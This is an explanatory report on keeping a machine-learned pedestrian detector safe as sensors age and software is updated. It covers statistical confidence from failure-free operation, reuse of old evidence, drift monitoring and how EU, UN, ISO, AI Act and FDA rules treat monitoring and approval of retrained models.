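The example fleet operates for five million hours a year and needs about seven months to reach 95% confidence. Wear alone requires only three updates in fifteen years, but a manufacturer that also ships other improvements might update every six months. Each version would then collect 2.5 million hours, enough for 92% confidence, before the next update reset the count to zero. After ten years, the fleet would have operated for 50 million hours without any version reaching 95%.

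The calculation also requires a period without any failure, which even a good detector may not achieve. If a dangerous failure means a miss that ends in serious injury, the fleet's true rate at release is 0.2 per million hours, a fifth of the target. At that rate, the fleet has only a 55% chance of completing three million hours without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or about eleven months. The fleet's safety case sets a stricter limit of 0.4 per million hours, and showing that the fleet meets it would take eighteen months without a failure. At the release rate, the fleet has a 22% chance of achieving that.

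The problem is much harder for other products. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than an average US driver. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even the safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing, states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

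Splitting the top claim into parts makes the problem more manageable because only the miss rate needs a completely new measurement after an update. The quarterly labelled sample already provides that measurement. The encounter rate carries over, and the injury risk per miss needs a review rather than millions of new hours. However, the top claim then depends on the quality of that review.

### When old evidence may count

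Manufacturers often argue that a product is "proven in use" or "globally at least equivalent" to an older one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, treat these as related claims that need a mathematical basis. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, say that assessors currently tend either to accept all the old evidence or to discard it.

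Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, looked for a middle way. Their assessor has some knowledge of the old system's probability of failure per demand, p_A, and a degree of confidence c that the new system's probability, p_B, is no higher:

P(p_B ≤ p_A) = c

Ordinary Bayesian inference would also require the assessor to specify how likely each possible pair of values is. Few people could justify that much detail, so the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, considers every distribution that fits the stated beliefs and reports the worst result.

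Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate for the new system is still one in 1,000, and further testing cannot lower it, because the assessor's beliefs allow both systems to fail exactly that often. If the assessor can also justify a 50% chance that the old system has no faults at all, the figure after 10,000 demands falls to 37 in a million. The example fleet cannot use this argument because its detector is known to miss 2% of people.

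Applying the old system's distribution to the new system can underestimate the probability of failure, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. In one of the examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about one in 1,000, and the new system then handles 100,000 demands without failure. Using the old distribution gives an expected failure probability of 9 in a million for the new system, but the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 26 in a million. The worst case is higher because the improvement may have removed only gross faults, which testing would soon have revealed anyway, and left smaller ones that testing rarely triggers.

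Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same idea to a change of season. A self-driving car has operated safely in winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that it is no more likely to fail in summer, when difficult scenarios are rarer. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this lower bound to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. The argument does not work from summer to winter. The model in the car also stays the same, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

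### Extending confidence step by step

Bishop and colleagues ask how far into the future a safe record justifies continued use. The idea has a precedent in aviation. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue that flight tests cannot show that an aircraft type will be safe for its whole life, but can support operating a small fleet for the first six months, and the record from those months then supports the next six.

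Let P be the assessor's confidence before release that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it does have faults, let x be its chance of surviving the past period without an accident. The probability of no accident over a future period k times as long is then at least the smallest value, over all x, of

(P + (1 − P)·x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)·x)

With P = 92% and k = 5, the worst case is x of about 0.7, and the formula gives 0.929/0.976, or 95%. One safe year therefore supports five more if the fleet stays the same size. If vehicles join at a steady rate, later years contain more driving, so one safe year supports only about a year and a half more.

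This result depends on strong assumptions. There must have been no accidents so far, since even one removes all confidence under this method. The system must have a real chance of being free of dangerous faults, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter over the period. Bishop and colleagues consider this plausible for a simple check that brakes for fixed obstacles in a closed environment, but not for a complete self-driving system. The probability of failure must stay constant, which they say is certain only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Past operation must also resemble future operation, and they warn against using a summer's record to predict winter.

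They would allow a record to continue across an upgrade if the manufacturer can convincingly show that the change does not reduce safety. The example fleet's update meets this condition for old lenses but not for new ones, where the replay in the previous section found that misses rose from 2% to 3%. The manufacturer therefore has to decide separately for each hardware group whether the old evidence still counts.

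### Drift without an update

Because of ageing, the failure rate can't be assumed constant even if the software never changes. Data from the example fleet's first seven months, when the lenses are only a few months old, might show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By year eight, the average miss rate is nearly twice as high, so the same data supports a limit of only about two dangerous failures per million hours.

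Littlewood and colleagues note that their mathematics also applies to one system in two environments, if the assessor believes the new environment is no more demanding. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, as a case where this belief was wrong. It is also wrong for an ageing product, since the manufacturer expects the lenses to get worse each year.

An update puts a better model on worn hardware. Over its 4.8 years in use, the old version missed 2.6% of encounters on average. The new version starts at 2.25% but rises above 2.6% after 1.4 years. From then on, it does worse than the average it was supposed to improve on, though still much better than the old model would on the same lenses. The manufacturer can adjust old evidence for the forecast wear, but the adjusted evidence is only as reliable as the forecast.

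Another gap in Bishop and colleagues' method is that it covers accidents caused by the system's design but excludes physical failures. A simple obstacle check might have no faults when new but start to fail once its sensor window is scratched, and no record of safe operation with a clear window would predict that.

### Automatic upkeep or fresh judgement

Supporters of automation argue that people cannot keep up with the work of maintaining safety cases. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe this work as currently largely manual, costly and prone to error. Software can rerun the tests, recalculate the limits, find every claim linked to a changed file and block a release if a result is missing. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such tools, including automatic release gates and machine-readable records of evidence.

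The opposing view is that automated checks miss the important errors. A program can recalculate the miss rate, but it won't flag that operators have started to rely on the detector unless someone has already made that reliance an indicator. The confidence c that a new version is no worse is also a judgement, and the results of Littlewood and colleagues depend heavily on it. Even advocates of automation keep people involved. Abeywickrama and colleagues reserve manual work for high-stakes claims, and Zheng and colleagues, who would let AI models draft contracts, insist on independent checks of the drafts.

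The evidence for full automation is weak. Nirujan and colleagues found that many studies propose designs or prototypes, but few test them in realistic production or over long periods. The tools also tend to cover separate parts of the process and rarely connect field signals, model history and human responsibility. Full automation may still work, but few if any manufacturers have relied on it for fifteen years.

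For the example fleet, human review also adds little work compared with the labelling, because three updates in fifteen years mean three reviews of an eight-line table. A manufacturer that released a new version every fortnight would have a much stronger reason to automate the review. For a slowly ageing fleet, a sensible division is to let software reopen any claim on its own but require a named engineer to close it.

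## Monitoring duties and approval of updates in standards and law

Once the named engineer has closed every reopened claim, the manufacturer is satisfied that the update is safe. Depending on the product and the country, someone outside the company may also have to approve it. In the EU, each type of road vehicle needs an authority's approval, called type approval, before it goes on sale. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes if it later suspects a defect. Unlike these laws, standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but they influence what authorities and courts regard as careful engineering.

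The vehicles in the example fleet work on building sites and in quarries with a human operator, so most of them would probably count as machinery in the EU. The EU rules for driverless road vehicles don't apply to them, but deal with worn sensors more directly than the machinery rules do.

### Driverless road vehicles in the EU

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a set area or on a set route, or that park themselves. It is binding and requires the manufacturer to have processes to keep the driving system safe and compliant over its lifetime. The first example of what they must cover is "wear and tear of components especially for sensors". That lifetime runs for as long as the driving system is available on the vehicle, so the duty doesn't end with the warranty.

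The manufacturer has three reporting deadlines:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|
| Without delay | Collisions that injure someone or cause serious damage |
| Within one month | Such collisions, driving outside the operating conditions, failures to reach a safe stop, and changes that fix a newly found serious safety problem |
| Every year | All of these, plus maintenance and repair problems, tampering, user errors and other events, as totals per hour or kilometre |

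The yearly report is the one that could reveal slow drift. In it, the manufacturer must show no inconsistency with the safety performance assessed before the vehicle went on sale, which amounts to a comparison with a frozen reference. The regulation doesn't define how large an inconsistency has to be to count. In its third year, the example fleet's miss rate is 0.50 ± 0.24 percentage points above that of the first year. One manufacturer might report this as an inconsistency, while another might attribute it to chance. The list of reportable events also has no specific entry for missed detections, so a manufacturer could complete it without measuring its miss rate.

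The vehicle's records are little help in detecting slow drift. The driving system must log events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and requests to a remote operator, but none of these occurs when the system misses a pedestrian who then steps aside. The recommended storage holds 2,500 time stamps, or about six months of use, after which new entries overwrite the oldest. At the periodic roadworthiness test, inspectors must be able to check the warning signal and, through an electronic interface, the system's functionality and software. A vehicle with a hazy lens could easily pass this test if the system has not detected a fault.

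The rules on changed hardware are stricter. At approval, the manufacturer must describe how each sensor is installed, including the surrounding material, its surface finish and the tolerance on the mounting angle. If it later changes a sensor component or an installation option, it must notify the authority, which assesses the change. A successor camera with a different image sensor would therefore need an assessment, but a new camera of the approved model would not.

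The regulation gives precise figures for the approval tests. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h. For overall risk, a footnote suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation when the vehicle enters the market, though the manufacturer may justify using another measure. A fleet that drives five million hours a year would need about six years without a death to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence. By then, the original detector in the example fleet is about to exceed its drift limit.

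Authorities also audit the organisation. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system (the company's processes for keeping the product safe) and must renew it at least every three years. It must also arrange independent internal audits, for example every two years. The auditors must be competent in ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, and in the earlier edition of ISO 21448, so these voluntary standards influence a binding approval.

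*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules from 24 March 2026. It added detailed requirements for automated valet parking, with a top speed of 30 km/h, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type and year for that use. It also widened the manufacturer's duty to make safety arrangements with other companies, which now covers any organisation involved in deploying the system. It did not change the provisions on wear and reporting.

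### When a software update needs approval

For updates, the EU regulation refers to UN Regulation 156, which is binding in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process, also valid for three years. Before each release, it must identify the target vehicles, check that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software, and assess whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must obtain an extension or a new approval. If an installation fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

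Retraining the pedestrian detector in a driverless vehicle would almost certainly affect the vehicle's approval, because detecting pedestrians is part of what the authority assessed. It is less clear whether the manufacturer would need approval to change one constant that corrects for a sagging camera mount. The change is tiny, but it alters every distance the system estimates.

The compatibility check covers which parts a vehicle has but takes little account of how worn they are. A vehicle with a clear lens and one with three points of haze have the same configuration if both carry the same camera. The update tested earlier, which raised misses on new lenses from 2% to 3%, could pass this check. The manufacturer would find the problem only if its safety assessment separated lenses by age.

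The EU regulation makes it easier to manage a mixed fleet. Each logged event must identify the software version in use at the time, so the manufacturer can compare versions. The manufacturer may also obtain a separate approval to distinguish software for vehicles already in use from software for new ones, for instance after a hardware change in production.

### Draft UN Regulation 185

A wider set of rules for automated driving is close to adoption. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, approved draft UN Regulation 185 at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, and the UN notified the countries concerned on 30 July. According to the notice (United Nations, 2026), the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object. It would enter into force that day, at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*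 gave a period of roughly one month, which does not match the formal notice for this regulation.

At the same time, the forum approved a global technical regulation, GTR No. 26, for countries such as the United States that do not use type approval. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and must explain in writing if it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

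A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that both texts depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on tests with fixed pass marks. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, summarised the draft global regulation's three levels of reporting in its comments to NHTSA: manufacturers notify authorities promptly of critical events, report significant events within a short period, and periodically report broader trends. Sidley adds that manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events and use the findings to revise their list of hazards. Ageing would most naturally appear in the trend reports, but only if the manufacturer measures something that ageing changes.

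According to GlobalAutoRegs, the work left for after June 2026 includes system updates, thresholds and the practical side of monitoring. A guidance document could follow in March 2027, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for the final draft amendments. A vehicle sold in 2027 could therefore spend its first two years under rules that the forum is still revising.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a manufacturer manages its data, model development, changes and monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this would avoid the need for a new approval for each model update. Companies that release updates often would benefit most. But a well-run process can still produce a bad model, and an authority that audits only the process might not see that an update performs worse on new lenses.

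Driver assistance systems fall under a separate regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024. It covers systems that help to control a vehicle while the driver remains responsible, and has its own sections on monitoring and software identification.

In the United States, NHTSA's binding Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, but it does not require them to measure perception performance regularly. In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, maintenance and continuous monitoring. The comment period runs until July 2027.

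### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the most relevant standard for a learned component in a car. Clause 14 covers safety during operation, including planning, field data, evaluation of risks found in the field, and countermeasures. It also covers retraining, followed by new validation, approval and deployment. The clause calls for continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, which is the reasoning at the core of a safety case. This suits ageing components because the review takes place even if the software has not changed.

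ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera that fails to recognise a person in low sun. It covers field monitoring after release, and its methods for verifying sensors include accelerated ageing tests. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the manufacturer's safety case, which is expected to cover the product's whole life, including maintenance and updates. It also calls for safety performance indicators.

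None of these standards determines when an authority must approve a retrained model. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the example fleet's manufacturer would have to approve the new version internally, but it would still need to check the law in each country where the vehicles operate. A manufacturer that meets only the legal minimum could have an approved update but no periodic review of its safety argument.

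### EU rules across sectors

The EU AI Act has the most explicit general duty to monitor. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and to use the data to check that the system still complies. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The Act does not specifically mention physical ageing, but a plan that covers lifetime performance would almost certainly have to address it.

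Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The article mentions this exception for systems that continue to learn in use, but the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also leaves out planned changes, so the exception should also cover a model that stays frozen between updates. For a fleet like the example, the original documents could allow retraining on images from worn lenses if the new version misses at most 4% of encounters for every lens age and season. Changing the limit or adding a new kind of camera would fall outside that plan.

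Amendments to the 2024 EU AI Act, agreed in 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus, postpone the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Road vehicles and aircraft are largely exempt from the Act's direct requirements, which the EU intends to build into the rules for those sectors.

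Whether the Act covers the example fleet is less clear. A safety component normally counts as high-risk only if the law for the product requires an outside body to assess it. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A detector whose parameters change only when the manufacturer releases an update arguably does not evolve by itself. If an authority agreed, the fleet could avoid both the outside assessment and the monitoring duty in Article 72, although its lenses age just as quickly. Negotiators in 2026 also disagreed about how far the AI Act should apply directly to machinery, so the manufacturer needs to check the amended text.

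The Machinery Regulation explicitly addresses ageing in its requirements for the strength of materials, where manufacturers must consider fatigue, corrosion and abrasion so that parts do not break. For sensors, ageing is only implied by the general duty to control risks over the machine's foreseeable lifetime. The regulation has no equivalent of Article 72, although machines must keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload.

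Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protective measures necessary. Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. The condition about protective measures makes the definition narrow. For example, if a workshop fits an unapproved camera that doubles the miss rate, the risk increases, but the change may not count as substantial if the remedy is to refit the right camera.

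The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for damage caused by a product that is defective because it lacks a software update needed for safety, if providing the update was within the manufacturer's control. The directive does not itself require anyone to monitor products or supply updates, but it gives manufacturers a financial reason to do both.

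Liability normally ends ten years after a product reaches the market, but the example fleet stays in use for fifteen, so liability would not cover the last five years, when the lenses are most worn. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If the update installed after 4.8 years counted as substantial, liability for the updated vehicles would last until year 14.8. Manufacturers therefore have some incentive to argue that an update is minor.

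Technical guidance to support these laws is still developing, so a manufacturer may have a legal duty to monitor without a reliable way to do it. ISO/IEC TS 22440, still in draft, covers the use of AI in safety functions across industries, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. NIST AI 800-4, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the practice of monitoring AI after deployment as immature. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) similarly states that the assessment of assisted and automated driving in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational".

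### Planned changes to medical devices

US medical device law has the clearest procedure for approving future retraining in advance. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission, but the plan is binding. The FDA finalised its non-binding guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

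A plan has three parts. The following invented example concerns a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms from three types of X-ray machine, whose image detectors age:

| Part of the plan | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the same network on newer images from the same three machine types |
| Modification protocol | How to collect data, retrain, test, release and monitor; the new version must find at least 90% of cancers on each machine type, with no more false alarms than before |
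| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the change, such as worse results on new detectors, and how the tests control them |

Suppose the program's sensitivity falls from 92% to 88% on one ageing machine type. The manufacturer retrains the network as planned, and the new version finds at least 91% of cancers on every type without raising more false alarms. This change is within the plan, so the manufacturer can release it, document it and tell users what has changed.

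If the new version reaches 94% on two machine types but only 89% on the third, it fails the protocol, even though its average is higher. The manufacturer can't lower the requirement to 89% after seeing the result. The plan also doesn't cover adding a fourth machine type, or changing the program's intended use by having it predict a patient's future cancer risk. These changes would need the usual regulatory assessment and probably a new submission.

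The procedure depends on the manufacturer foreseeing how the device will age. If the detectors develop an unexpected kind of noise, the planned tests may not include it, and an unsafe model could pass them. The plan also governs changes more than the periods between them. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, but a gradual loss of two percentage points in sensitivity may not lead to a report. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, including the effects of drift.

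### Aviation

Aviation has strict general rules but is still developing specific ones for learned components. Operators and manufacturers must already report safety-related occurrences, and any change that appreciably affects an aircraft's airworthiness needs approval. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, NPA 2025-07. The joint industry standard ARP6983/ED-324, which is meant to describe an acceptable development process, was still a draft then. Its first edition concentrates on models that engineers train before release and then freeze. Freezing a model removes the risk of uncontrolled learning in flight, but the sensors that supply its data still age.

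### Few thresholds and reports built around incidents

A common criticism is that the new rules contain few numbers. Sidley notes that the draft global regulation sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. For example, it requires that the system not cause a collision and that it detect relevant objects. Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a "competent and careful human driver" means little until someone defines how to measure it. It also warns that a safety case without independent assessment could become a self-attestation, with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its product is safe enough.

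An authority can see that the manufacturer has a process for sensor wear, but without numerical limits it has no standard way to tell whether a miss rate of 3%, 4% or 5% should trigger action. Two manufacturers with the same hardware could choose different limits and both have their processes approved. The UK has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, according to the October 2026 summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

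Incident reports have a different weakness, because injuries are a lagging indicator. Even over the example fleet's first six years, the expected number of serious injuries is only about 8.25 without a correction, compared with 6 if the lenses did not wear. Chance typically moves such a count by more than two. In a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, there is a 29% chance of no serious injury in those six years.

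Consumer Reports asks for reports to include exposure data, such as the distance driven with the system switched on, because crash counts mean little without it. Exposure data would certainly help, since ten injuries in 5 million hours is ten times the rate of ten in 50 million, but it would not solve the problem of small numbers.

Indicators that change before anyone is injured are more promising. The European Commission presented a study of such indicators to the UN working group in October 2026, based on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a random crash was paired with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identified the crash about 88% of the time, and the time to a possible collision did so about 83% of the time. But figures from a vehicle's worn camera leave out the people it misses, so regulators would still need a labelled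 sample.

### When support ends or the owner changes

Even where the duty to monitor is clear, it can be unclear who is responsible for an old product. Under the EU rules for driverless vehicles, the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety over its lifetime. If the certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system expires, the authority treats this as a change to the approval and may withdraw the approval. The threat of withdrawal puts pressure on an active manufacturer but has little effect if the company has closed. Withdrawal also does not ensure that anyone will label images, retrain the model or pay for new lenses.

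The approval documents have to remain available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle type ends. A vehicle built on the last day of production and used for fifteen years could therefore be in service for five years after the documents are no longer available. A later owner or service company might then have no access to the release tests to compare current performance against. For long-lived products, it would make sense to keep the frozen reference and the safety case until the last unit leaves service.

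IAMTS and CITA, which represent testing and vehicle inspection organisations, divide checks over a vehicle's life between the manufacturer, the national safety authority and the owner or operator. Only the manufacturer has data from the whole fleet, but the authority can compel a correction, and the owner knows about events the others cannot see, such as a stone hitting the windscreen. A sale can disrupt this arrangement, because the new owner of a used site vehicle may use an independent workshop, move the vehicle from a clean building site to a dusty quarry, or refuse to upload video.

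The UK has begun to examine whether authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, which would let one supplier's system go into several vehicle types without repeated assessments. But the supplier might withhold information, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible. If a supplier's detector misses people because the vehicle manufacturer's windscreen has hazed over, each company could argue that its own part met the specification. A component contract like the one described earlier would largely prevent this dispute if it also specified who monitors the haze.

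### The case for goal-based rules

Goal-based rules set an outcome and leave the manufacturer to show how its product achieves that outcome. The main argument for them is that no single miss rate suits every product. The example fleet's 4% limit assumes one encounter an hour. A vehicle with ten encounters an hour and the same risk per miss would need a limit of 0.4% to keep injuries at the same rate. A legal limit of 4% for both would allow ten times as many injuries with the second vehicle, while a limit of 0.4% would ban the first without good reason.

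Fixed rules also become outdated. A minimum sharpness for camera images might suit today's detectors but be too strict for one trained on hazy images, and irrelevant to a vehicle that uses radar instead. The draft global regulation does not require any particular technology. Goal-based rules can also work in countries with very different legal systems, which Sidley sees as one of the draft's purposes.

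These are good reasons not to write a single miss rate into law, but they do not justify leaving out numbers altogether. Manufacturers could set their own drift limit, action level and longest permitted lead time before release, and the authority could check the reasoning. The yearly report would then give the measured rate, its uncertainty and the trend for each hardware group. EU Regulation 2022/1426 already requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria before approval and show each year that performance has not become inconsistent with the original assessment. Asking them to report both the criteria and the yearly performance as numbers would keep the flexibility and make slow drift much harder to overlook.

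### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | Status | Monitoring and reporting | When a changed model needs approval | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426, amended by 2026/481 | Binding | Immediate, one-month and yearly reports | If approved features change, through UN Regulation 156 | Named, including sensor wear |
| UN Regulation 156 | Binding where applied | Records of updates and vehicle configurations | If the update affects an approved system | Not a specific topic |
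| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Adoption due at the end of January 2027 unless over one-fifth object | Monitoring and reports after sale | Rules on updates still under discussion | Part of safety over the vehicle's life |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Field data and periodic review of the safety argument | Retraining leads to new validation and approval | Covered by periodic review |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Field monitoring | No legal approval | Named in sensor verification |
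| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Indicators linked to the safety case | No legal approval | Covered by life-cycle requirements |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Lifetime monitoring plan and incident reports | After a substantial modification that was not planned | Implied |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | No general duty to monitor model performance | After a substantial modification, or if an assessed type changes in a way that may affect compliance | Named for materials, implied for sensors |
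| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding through national law, for products sold from December 2026 | None, but liability for missing safety updates | Does not deal with approval | Implied |
| FDA change control plan | Optional, binding once authorised | Monitoring set out in the plan, besides incident reports | If a significant change is outside the plan | Implied |
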